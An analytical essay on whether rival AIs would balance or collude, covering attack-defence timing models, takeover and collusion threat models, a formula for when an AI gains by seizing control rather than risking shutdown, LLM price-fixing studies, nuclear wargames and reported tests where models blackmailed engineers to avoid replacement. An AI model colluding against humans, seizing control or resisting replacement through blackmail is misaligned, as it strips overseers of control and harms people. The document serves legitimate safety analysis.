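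They suggest limiting the resources AIs can use, which would slow both attack and defence. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the follower is 51 days behind the leader. The follower's defence would be ready on day 101, one day too late. If scarce resources made attack and defence each take 50% longer but the lag stayed the same, the attack would take 150 days and the follower would be safe after 126. If faster AIs instead cut the attack to 10 days and the defence to 5, with the same lag, the follower's defence would not be ready until day 56, long after the attack.

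### Relaxing the assumptions

The table below lists the simple model's eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop the first four in later versions of the model and discuss the other four more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Each AI attacks or defends as soon as it can | The leader may hold back if a failed attack would hurt it enough |
| The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend | Very little, because a follower that attacks risks being struck first |
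| Each AI knows whether it is ahead | Both attack less and defend more |
| There are only two AIs | Dominance becomes harder, since the leader must beat every rival |
| Attacks always work on undefended AIs and never on defended ones | The leader's advantage in ability matters, as well as its lead in time |
| There is only one round | A balance could break down later |
| Neither AI knows what the other has decided | A follower that sees an attack coming can respond |
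| The AIs cannot make a deal | Trade could give the leader a reason to keep the peace |

Once the leader can choose, its decision depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose winning is worth 100 to it, leaving the follower alone is worth 50, and a failed attack is worth 40. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in six. The leader would need better than even odds if retaliation or lost trade lowered the value of a failed attack to 0. The same would be true if a failed attack were still worth 40 but winning were worth only 60, as it might be to an AI that cares little about the distant future. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it may be more feasible to change what AIs value and believe than to change attack times or lags directly.

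Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving each AI less information about its opponents, so that none can be confident of winning. This conflicts with the bargaining theory of war. In Fearon's account, hidden strength is a cause of war because it leads one side to demand too much. The two views differ because the Lag-Attack-Defence model rules out deals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that a follower has no reason to make concessions to a leader who would still gain by attacking afterwards. If AIs could make binding promises, as some research on program equilibrium suggests, secrecy would look much less attractive.

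An AI is less able to dominate when it has more rivals. If a leader has an 80 percent chance of defeating any one rival and the attacks are independent, its chance of defeating all four of four rivals is 41 percent, and its chance of defeating all nine of nine is 13 percent. But rivals that run on similar software may share a weakness, so a single method could defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see some value in AIs that differ from one another. They acknowledge, however, that a more varied population is harder to align with one method, and that having more AI projects makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems, or to detect and disable dangerous ones.

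The model assumes a single round, which may be its most important assumption for whether a balance would last. A completed defence in the model works for good, but in reality someone may invent a new weapon. If a balance had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. If the annual risk started at 1 percent but halved every ten years, the balance would have about an 82 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. So for a balance to last, the annual risk has to keep falling, even if it is already low.

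### How close the leading developers are

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. Other measures also show mostly short leads. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months. According to The Decoder, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and models typically held it for about seven weeks.

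Users show little preference among the leading AI models. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put four American companies within 22 points of one another on a chess-style rating based on which answers people preferred. At that gap, people would prefer the first-ranked model's answer to the fourth's about 53 percent of the time. The rating measures how much people like a model's answers, so two models with similar ratings could still differ greatly in their ability to plan a cyberattack.

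The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. The gap may be narrowing. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A follower could download either model but would still need the computing power to run it at scale.

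All these figures come from models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that kept its best system private could have a much longer lead than outsiders knew.

Even the short leads are long in the Lag-Attack-Defence model. If an attack took 6 days and a defence took 3, as in the first case above, a leader with a seven-week (49-day) head start would win easily. It would also win if the attack took 30 days. A close commercial race therefore protects the followers only if disabling a rival takes longer than the lead plus the time needed to prepare a defence. Disabling a rival probably would take much longer today, since an attack in this sense has to remove the rival's power permanently, not just break into its computers for a week. But the relevant attack time is how long an attack by future AIs would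 take.

### Whether automated research would widen the gap

Cotra worries most that a lead of a few months could become far more important once AIs do most AI research. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, the company's AI is only about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If ability doubled every month, the same lead would make it eight times as capable, and if ability doubled every two weeks, about 90 times. The rival would be improving just as quickly but would face a much stronger opponent at any given moment.

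Bostrom made a related argument, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while its rival's AI doesn't start driving most of its own improvement until month 15. The simple Lag-Attack-Defence model leaves this out because its result depends only on the timing of the attack and the defence. If ability also affects who wins, a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up favours the leader.

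A follower could narrow the gap by learning from what the leader has published, hiring its staff, stealing its model, or using more computing power. If progress slowed near some limit, the follower would catch up. Cotra herself says the outcome depends on how fast the takeoff is. If it is fast, she sees a good chance that the leading company's AI becomes vastly more powerful than everyone else's, and governments may have nothing except that company's AI to defend them from it.

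She considers trying to keep several companies level but sees two problems. A tighter race leaves less time for safety work, and nobody can precisely control the gap between companies. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train AIs to obey the law instead of the company. Both rules would need an outside party to check compliance. Selling internal models would get them to defenders sooner, but also to criminals and hostile governments, so the rule's value depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same AI.

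### Attack and defence as both sides grow stronger

The *offence-defence balance* is how easy attack is compared with defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that it can change because both sides invest more, even if neither increases its investment faster than the other. People often treat the balance as a fixed feature of a technology.

In their model of an invasion, the attacker can concentrate its forces at a few places, while the defender has to guard every place that could be attacked. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for 100 soldiers from each side, the defenders are spread evenly, and the attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they face. If both armies have 100 soldiers, all the attackers go to one crossing, meet ten defenders, and 80 break through. With 200 on each side, the attackers fill two crossings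 and 120 break through. With 400 on each side, only 80 break through. With 500, the defender can put 50 soldiers at every crossing and no attackers break through. Increasing the size of both armies therefore helps the attacker while each crossing is lightly defended, but eventually helps the defender as every crossing becomes well guarded.

Software flaws follow a similar pattern. A flaw is useful to an attacker only if the defender has not found and fixed it. If a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *a* of them at random while the defender finds *d*, the attacker can expect to have a(N − d)/N that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, the results are:

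| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws known only to the attacker, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better AI tools for both sides therefore help attackers until each side finds about half the flaws, and then help defenders. But an attacker who needs only one way in remains dangerous for much longer. Even if each side finds 99 of 100 flaws, there is a 99 percent chance that the attacker knows the one the defender missed.

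Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better if both sides tend to discover the same software flaws, which might happen if they use similar AI tools. Their model assumes that no new flaws appear. Defenders who find nearly every old flaw will still fall behind if their programmers, or the AIs that write their code, add new ones faster than the tools can find them. They therefore expected AI to favour defence in the long run only if it becomes able to find flaws faster than new ones are added, and they found that in the short run it could favour either side.

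Recent evidence from cybersecurity is mixed on whether a balance would last. Cotra notes that AIs can now discover a huge range of flaws in important software, and that developers have to rely on AI to find and patch them fast enough. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Newer standards do not have these weaknesses, so a defence exists. But the companies do not expect to finish moving their own systems to those standards until the first half of 2027, though they expect to move the most critical systems sooner. They had earlier planned to take several years.

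In the terms of the Lag-Attack-Defence model, defence here takes months, even for companies with excellent AI and strong reasons to hurry. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and defenders have a head start because the people who found the weaknesses reported them to the American government. A developer that wanted to dominate its rivals would have kept them secret. So with AI, finding weaknesses currently seems faster than fixing them, at least in systems that millions of people use, but whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends heavily on who finds the weaknesses first.

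Other kinds of conflict may never reach the stage where defence wins. For missile attacks on a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth in both sides' arsenals to keep helping the attacker. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing and both sides double their missiles, twice as many will get through. The defender probably cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Swarms of defensive drones might avoid this problem because they can hover and coordinate. A balance between AIs would have to hold in every important kind of conflict, since a leading AI can choose the one where its rivals are weakest.

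### When strong defence is dangerous

When attacking is easy, states have more reason to fear one another and to strike first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they spend heavily on weapons and still fight large wars. A large advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less destructive. If attack starts with a large advantage, a shift towards defence could therefore leave both states worse off until defence becomes strong enough to keep the peace.

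Tobias Baumann has a different objection to strong defence. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, he argues that it may be an even bigger concern for s-risks than strong attack, because nobody can deter a power that is safe from invasion. The beings living under that power would have no protection from their own rulers. He thinks it fairly plausible that defence would be this strong if civilisation spreads into space, since the distances between galaxies might make attacks impractical.

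Strong defence would also not prevent some kinds of extortion, even if it prevented conquest. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Alice threatens to mistreat animals that Bob cares about. She can breed the animals and mistreat them on her own territory, and if her defences are impenetrable, Bob can neither rescue them nor punish her.

The weight Baumann's point deserves depends on what other powers would do if they could attack. Suppose one of ten equally strong powers is cruel. If defence is perfect, the cruel power keeps its tenth of all resources. If attack is easy and a war leaves one random winner, the cruel power has a 10 percent chance of getting everything, so the expected share under cruel rule is the same. Easy attack reduces that share only if the other nine would join forces against cruelty, and increases it if cruel powers are better at conquest. The record of foreign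 intervention against Hitler, Stalin and Mao gives little reason to be confident that others would step in before a cruel ruler threatened them.

For someone who gives suffering enough weight, cruelty in one power's secure tenth could outweigh all the good the other nine do. The same strong defences could make extinction or a worldwide dictatorship much less likely, so people who fear those outcomes most have good reason to disagree with Baumann. Either way, basic rules against deliberate cruelty would be much easier to agree on before each power had a region that no one else could enter.

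### What the history of states adds

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how many great powers make the world most stable. They disagree partly because "stable" can mean either that the number of powers stays the same or that the powers rarely fight.

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that a system of many powers is more stable than a system of two. Five powers form ten pairs and ten powers form 45, so a larger number gives states more chances to trade and to share interests with one another's enemies. Each state also has less attention to give any one quarrel. Deutsch and Singer supposed that a conflict could not escalate far unless a government gave it at least about a tenth of its foreign-policy attention. A government with one rival can give that rival all of its attention, but in a system of twelve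 powers an equal division leaves less than a tenth for each rival. The argument was mostly theoretical, with little data behind it. They also accepted that a system of many powers would eventually destroy itself as states dropped out, though they expected two tightly opposed blocs to be even less stable.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, because each of the two knows who its main opponent is and depends little on allies. When there were several great powers, allies drew one another into war in 1914, and countries that might have stopped Hitler in the 1930s left the job to others. Waltz compared this history with the first two decades of the Cold War, the only modern case of a world with two great powers. Both had nuclear weapons for most of that time, and Waltz later gave those weapons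 much of the credit for the peace.

William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with one dominant power is stable. He compared the economic output and military spending of leading states since the nineteenth century and found that the United States was further ahead than Britain had ever been. He argued that the gap was too large for any other state to compete for first place, so the most dangerous kind of rivalry would disappear. He had less than a decade of American dominance to study. His case also rested partly on geography, since America is an ocean away from the other major powers, while a challenger in Europe or Asia would alarm its neighbours first. AIs that can reach one another over the internet may not be separated in this way.

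Nuno Monteiro disagreed in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He accepted that a single great power cannot fight another great power, but pointed out that it can fight weaker states, which have nobody to protect them. The United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of its time at war. Monteiro and Wohlforth were partly counting different kinds of war. The absence of great-power war matters most to anyone worried about extinction, while Monteiro's evidence is more relevant to how a dominant AI or its owner might treat everyone else.

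The data cannot settle the argument, because since 1815 there has been only one long period with many great powers, one with two, and one with a single dominant power. These periods also differed in weapons, trade and forms of government. Two world wars broke out in the 130 years before the Cold War. At that rate, the chance of avoiding another from 1945 to 1991 would have been about 49 percent, even if having two superpowers made no difference. Smaller wars between great powers were more common before 1945, so their absence during the Cold War would be stronger evidence. But China fought the United States in Korea, so whether there were any such wars depends on whether China counted as a great power at the time.

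More detailed measurements have not helped much. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey (1972), in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965*, measured how concentrated power was among the major states at five-year intervals. Greater concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century but less in the twentieth, so a prediction based on the first period would have been wrong for the second.

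States also change rank more slowly than AI models. Britain took decades to lose its lead, while the top AI model has typically stayed there for about seven weeks. In Powell's theory, a change in power leads to war only if it is large compared with what a war would destroy, so frequent small changes at the top need not be dangerous. The balance would be in most danger if automated research allowed one of those brief leads to grow very large.

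## Whether rival AIs would check each other or collude

A balance of power between AIs protects people only if the AIs oppose one another. Much of the case for having rival AIs depends on this opposition, for example on one AI blocking another's attempt to exterminate humanity. But the AIs might collude against the people who rely on them to check each other. Two AIs that want different things could both gain by removing human control and dividing what humans now hold.

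### Why rivals might side with each other

Cotra describes a future in which every country's military depends on AI to defend against other countries' AI. She expects developers to train these systems in broadly similar ways, and thinks the training could easily reward AIs for undermining human control. If the AIs that run the American and Chinese militaries are both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments instead of checking each other, even if they don't share a goal.

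Similar training makes collusion more likely because both AIs could have the same fault. It could also give them the same goal. If both want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, they have no reason to compete over who makes them. Even exact copies would be rivals, though, if each wanted power for itself.

Thane Ruthenis argued in a post on the Alignment Forum that AIs with conflicting goals would ally against humans for the same reason that powerful people often unite. Oligarchs who fear and hate each other still exploit the same population. He imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations off against each other by secretly offering to help one of them. The nations detest each other, but they understand each other well and talk constantly, while the tribe meets them only occasionally. The second nation learns of the offer and makes its rival a better one, so the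 tribe loses. Superintelligent AIs could likewise negotiate much faster and more precisely with one another than with humans.

He also expects AIs to be able to make pacts in ways humans can't. They might check each other's code, or jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. Humans who had not solved alignment could not tell whether such a successor shared their values, so they could not safely join such a pact.

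Rivalry between colonial powers sometimes helped weaker peoples, but only while it lasted. In eighteenth-century North America, France and Britain both fought alongside native allies, and some native nations got good terms by bargaining with both. They lost much of their bargaining power after Britain drove France out in 1763.

### Why a pact might fall apart

A pact between AIs against humans faces the same bargaining problems as any other deal. The AIs would have to agree on how to divide the gains without knowing each other's strength. Power would also shift quickly during a takeover, so whichever AI became stronger would have a reason to take everything, and both would know this beforehand.

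Each AI could also gain by informing on the other. Suppose two AIs each get 10 by continuing to serve humans. If both join a takeover, it succeeds 80 percent of the time and gives each of them 50, for an expected value of 40. If one informs, the takeover fails and the other gets nothing. An AI that thinks its partner will inform with probability *x* expects 40(1 − x) from joining. If humans offer no reward for informing, joining is better than continuing to serve as long as *x* is below 75 percent. If they offer a reward of 20, joining is better than informing only when *x* is below 50 percent. If they offer more than 40, informing is better whatever the partner does.

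A plot is harder to sustain when more AIs take part. If ten AIs are involved and each independently has a 10 percent chance of informing, the chance that nobody informs is 35 percent. Each AI's share of the gains also shrinks as more join, so humans can win one over with a smaller reward. But if similar training has made all ten act alike, so that either all inform or none do, the chance that nobody informs is 90 percent.

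Humans would have their own commitment problem, because an AI that reported a plot might expect them to shut it down instead of rewarding it. They would also have to tell true reports from false ones, since an AI could accuse an innocent rival to claim the reward. An aligned AI would be the best informer because it would need no reward.

Humans might also fail to agree on a single offer. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* suggests that rival human groups could bid for an AI's allegiance. One group might then offer it more to attack another group than humanity as a whole would offer it to keep the peace.

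### What one power-seeking AI might do to the rest

The same paper contains a conjecture about several AIs, but its formal results cover only one AI and one human authority. In its model, humans shut the AI down with probability *p* at each step. The AI can instead pay a one-time cost *C* to seize control, and the attempt always succeeds. A reward one step later is worth γ times as much to the AI as the same reward now. If *C* is measured in steps' worth of reward, the AI gains by seizing control when:

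C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

For a patient AI with γ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step, the right-hand side is about 49. The AI will seize control if doing so means giving up less than 49 steps of reward. If humans reduced the chance of shutdown to 0.1 percent, it would seize control only if that meant giving up less than about 8 steps. Humans could therefore promise to use the off-switch less often as one of their terms, though this would leave them less able to stop an AI that turned out to be faulty.

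The paper's theorem assumes that both sides know each other's incentives. If the AI would lose by seizing control, a stable peace is possible. If the AI would gain, a stable peace is impossible, because either the AI attacks or humans shut it down first. The theorem also rules out a stable peace when the AI would neither gain nor lose, but this requires the extra assumption that an indifferent AI might attack anyway. The paper gives only an informal proof.

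The paper conjectures that one AI with an incentive to seize power could destabilize a whole system of AIs by starting an arms race or a conflict that draws in the others. If so, peace would probably require that no advanced AI could gain from a takeover. The paper proves nothing about this case and leaves it to future work.

The conjecture may well depend on whether the other AIs would defend humans or join in a takeover. If they would defend humans, an AI attempting a takeover might lose 60 steps of reward instead of 20, and one that would have attacked if it were alone would no longer gain by attacking. If they would join in, it might lose fewer than 20. So one power-seeking AI is most dangerous if the others are willing to collude with it.

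### Ten chances or one

Shared faults also weaken the argument for relying on several AIs instead of one. If ten AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent. If every developer uses the same method, and it works either for all ten AIs or for none, that chance falls to 10 percent. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should put the chance at about 38 percent, the average of the two.

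| Aligned AIs that humanity needs | Independent draws | Even odds of either | One shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 9% | 10% |

If humanity needs three of the ten AIs to be aligned, a shared draw is slightly better than independent draws, because one success aligns all ten. But a shared draw also raises the chance that all ten are misaligned from 35 percent to 90 percent, and in that case no AI would report a plot out of concern for humans.

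### Whether today's models make the same mistakes

Nobody can yet measure how closely the alignment of future AIs will be linked. A rough substitute is to check whether models from different developers get the same questions wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

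Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared failure, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten sets of questions. They also compressed the models' answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts to see which models had similar underlying writing patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, shared failure fell from 0.17 for the most similar pairs to 0.09 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs therefore failed together more often than chance would predict.

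Leading models may share more errors than these averages suggest. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers. They were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across a larger group of leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between developers and 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini, so whether models came from the same developer made almost no difference. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07.

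In the ten-AI example, the probability of a shared draw is also the correlation between any two AIs' alignment. If that correlation were 0.56, the chance of at least one aligned AI would be 34 percent. But errors on test questions may be weak evidence about goals, and some results suggest that AIs are more independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. A correlation of 0.12 would raise the chance of at least one aligned AI to 59 percent.

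Some answers counted as shared errors may be correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of them wrong and chose the same wrong answer on ten, about twice as often as their answering habits would predict. The excess was not statistically significant for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. On one question, all four models tested chose D when the answer key gave B, so the key could have been wrong.

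Faulty answer keys would matter most for the best models, because those models make few real mistakes. Suppose two models each make real mistakes on 5 percent of two-choice questions, independently of each other, and 3 percent of the official answers are wrong. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding false answers barely changed their results, but they tested this on weaker models that made many more real mistakes.

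Some evidence also suggests that similar training is not enough to create shared faults. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with the same method for rewarding preferred answers, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The experiment was too small to rule out that the much longer training of leading models creates shared faults.

### Price-fixing between AI agents

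Pricing experiments test collusion more directly. If sellers all keep their prices high, they all profit at their customers' expense, but each can make more by undercutting the rest. The first such study with language models, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), found that pairs of GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price without communicating or being told to collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive price in 76 percent of runs with one version of the instructions, and in 29 percent with a version that mentioned the benefits of undercutting.

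*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which differences between sellers break up collusion. The agents set prices for up to 1,000 rounds and could not talk to each other. Most ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, and their instructions specified how much to value future profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 22% |
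| One patient agent and one that wants only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A language model and an older kind of learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Three identical patient agents | 36% |
| Four identical patient agents | 11% |
| Five identical patient agents | 3% |

These results give some support to people who want many different AIs, since four or five sellers colluded less than two did. But pairing models of different ability had almost no effect on the price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The newer GPT-5-mini also colluded more. Two patient copies priced 57 percent above the competitive level. When one copy cared only about immediate profit, they still priced 36 percent above it.

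The AIs in a balance of power would probably come from different developers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four AI sellers in a market for 200 rounds and repeated this 20 times for each of 11 combinations of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. A seller that cut its price from about 2.05 to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and leave each rival with 0.08.

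Four copies of Claude nevertheless earned 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, and four copies of Gemini earned 72 percent. DeepSeek's model earned 24 percent. OpenAI's earned none, because its prices drifted above the level that would maximize a monopoly's profit. Overall, markets with a mixture of models were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, and only the market with one model from each developer was clearly less collusive than the single-model average. Adding Gemini tended to increase collusion, while adding Claude tended to reduce it. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might behave differently.

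An earlier study, *Institutional AI* (2026), compared pairs of models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. According to Lee, pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. So using models from several developers does not reliably prevent collusion, though in Lee's markets the amount of collusion depended heavily on which models took part.

Gemini did the most to raise prices in Lee's markets but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which slightly undercut it and took some of its customers. AIs plotting against humans could face a similar problem if the first to act took most of the risk, because each would prefer that another go first.

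Agents that can talk to each other may make explicit deals and then break them. In Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under false names. The models bought drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), it then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, so this first breach of the deal saved customers only a cent.

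People can also change the incentives. Garra found that a warning against collusion lowered prices only partly, while making agents pay expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level. A new competitor lowered them further. Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction not to collude worked better, pushing GPT-5-mini's prices below the competitive level. In *Institutional AI*, a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

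These agents were serving their owners when they kept prices high, because they had been instructed to make money. The experiments show that AIs can coordinate at the expense of outsiders, but not that they would try to overthrow the people they work for. Without binding commitments, a pact against humans would probably also be harder to sustain than high prices, because a seller can punish a cheat in the next round, while an AI betrayed during a takeover might not get another chance.

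## What experiments with AI agents show

Most arguments about rival AIs concern systems that don't exist yet. But researchers can already put AI agents in charge of simulated countries, tell them they are about to be replaced, or make them share a budget with agents that serve other people.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes wargames played by five language models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, though they rarely used nuclear weapons.

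A more recent tournament had much more violent results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention, and neither leader saw the other's choice until both had decided.

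Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Nuclear threats usually failed to make the other side back down. Opponents became less aggressive after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear moves for which Payne could track the response, and after 18 percent of those involving tactical nuclear use or worse. Real nuclear states succeeded in about 20 percent of their compellent threats, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the historical data required the target to give in to a demand, while Payne counted any milder response. His figures may also miss successful deterrence, since he didn't count a rival as backing down if it only held its position.

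Credible threats did not reliably prevent escalation. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and their game ended after seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted 40 turns. Each pair played only once, and in different crises, so the difference may come from the scenario as much as from the model.

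Claude's behavior also shows why it could be hard to reassure a rival. Its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but went beyond them 70 percent of the time at middle levels. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust to it.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it held back, and won six of the eight with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its most extreme moves rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not completely separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

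The rules made compromise unattractive because every game produced a winner and a loser, so, unlike in Fearon's model, no deal could be better for both sides than fighting. Random accidents also replaced 5 to 15 percent of nuclear moves, always with something one to three steps more extreme. These accidents caused two of the three all-out wars by replacing less extreme actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

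*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports calmer results than Payne's when AI players set their own aims. Two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, and avoided it again when the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also invent their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list, so the researchers do not know which difference explains the calmer results.

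Smaller changes to a prompt can matter too. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which one of two countries has nuclear weapons and the other doesn't, and varied only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and much less when it emphasised norms. Earlier work cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that running the same prompt again could change a model's decision.

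Even the names of the countries can affect whether a model attacks. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, a small experiment by Fitoussi (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 played both sides of the same crisis. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. Claude Opus 5.5 did not treat nationalities differently in this way.

So these games are weak evidence of how warlike AIs are in general, but better evidence that an AI's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another. If League and Dawson are right about the effect of goals, a government could make its AI much more dangerous by ordering it to win a dispute rather than manage it.

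### Blackmail and other threats

The best-known test of whether AIs make threats, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), looked at threats against humans. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals and access to email at fictional companies. Some models then learned that the company planned to replace them, and others learned that its plans now conflicted with their goals.

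In one scenario, a model could try to prevent its replacement by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. Such blackmail is deterrence by an AI that has found out what a person fears. But because Anthropic designed the scenarios so that harmful behaviour was the only way for a model to avoid replacement or achieve its goal, the rates are not an estimate of how often these models would blackmail anyone in ordinary work.

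According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says that all Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have stopped blackmailing in the tests and have perfect scores. However, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests. After this training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

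Their experiments with the older Claude Sonnet 4 suggest why. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and improved its behaviour more broadly.

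A developer that wants its AI to make fewer threats can therefore train it to do so. A company has good reason to stop its AI from blackmailing its own staff, but less reason to stop it from threatening a rival if the threats would benefit the company. The tests do not cover that second case.

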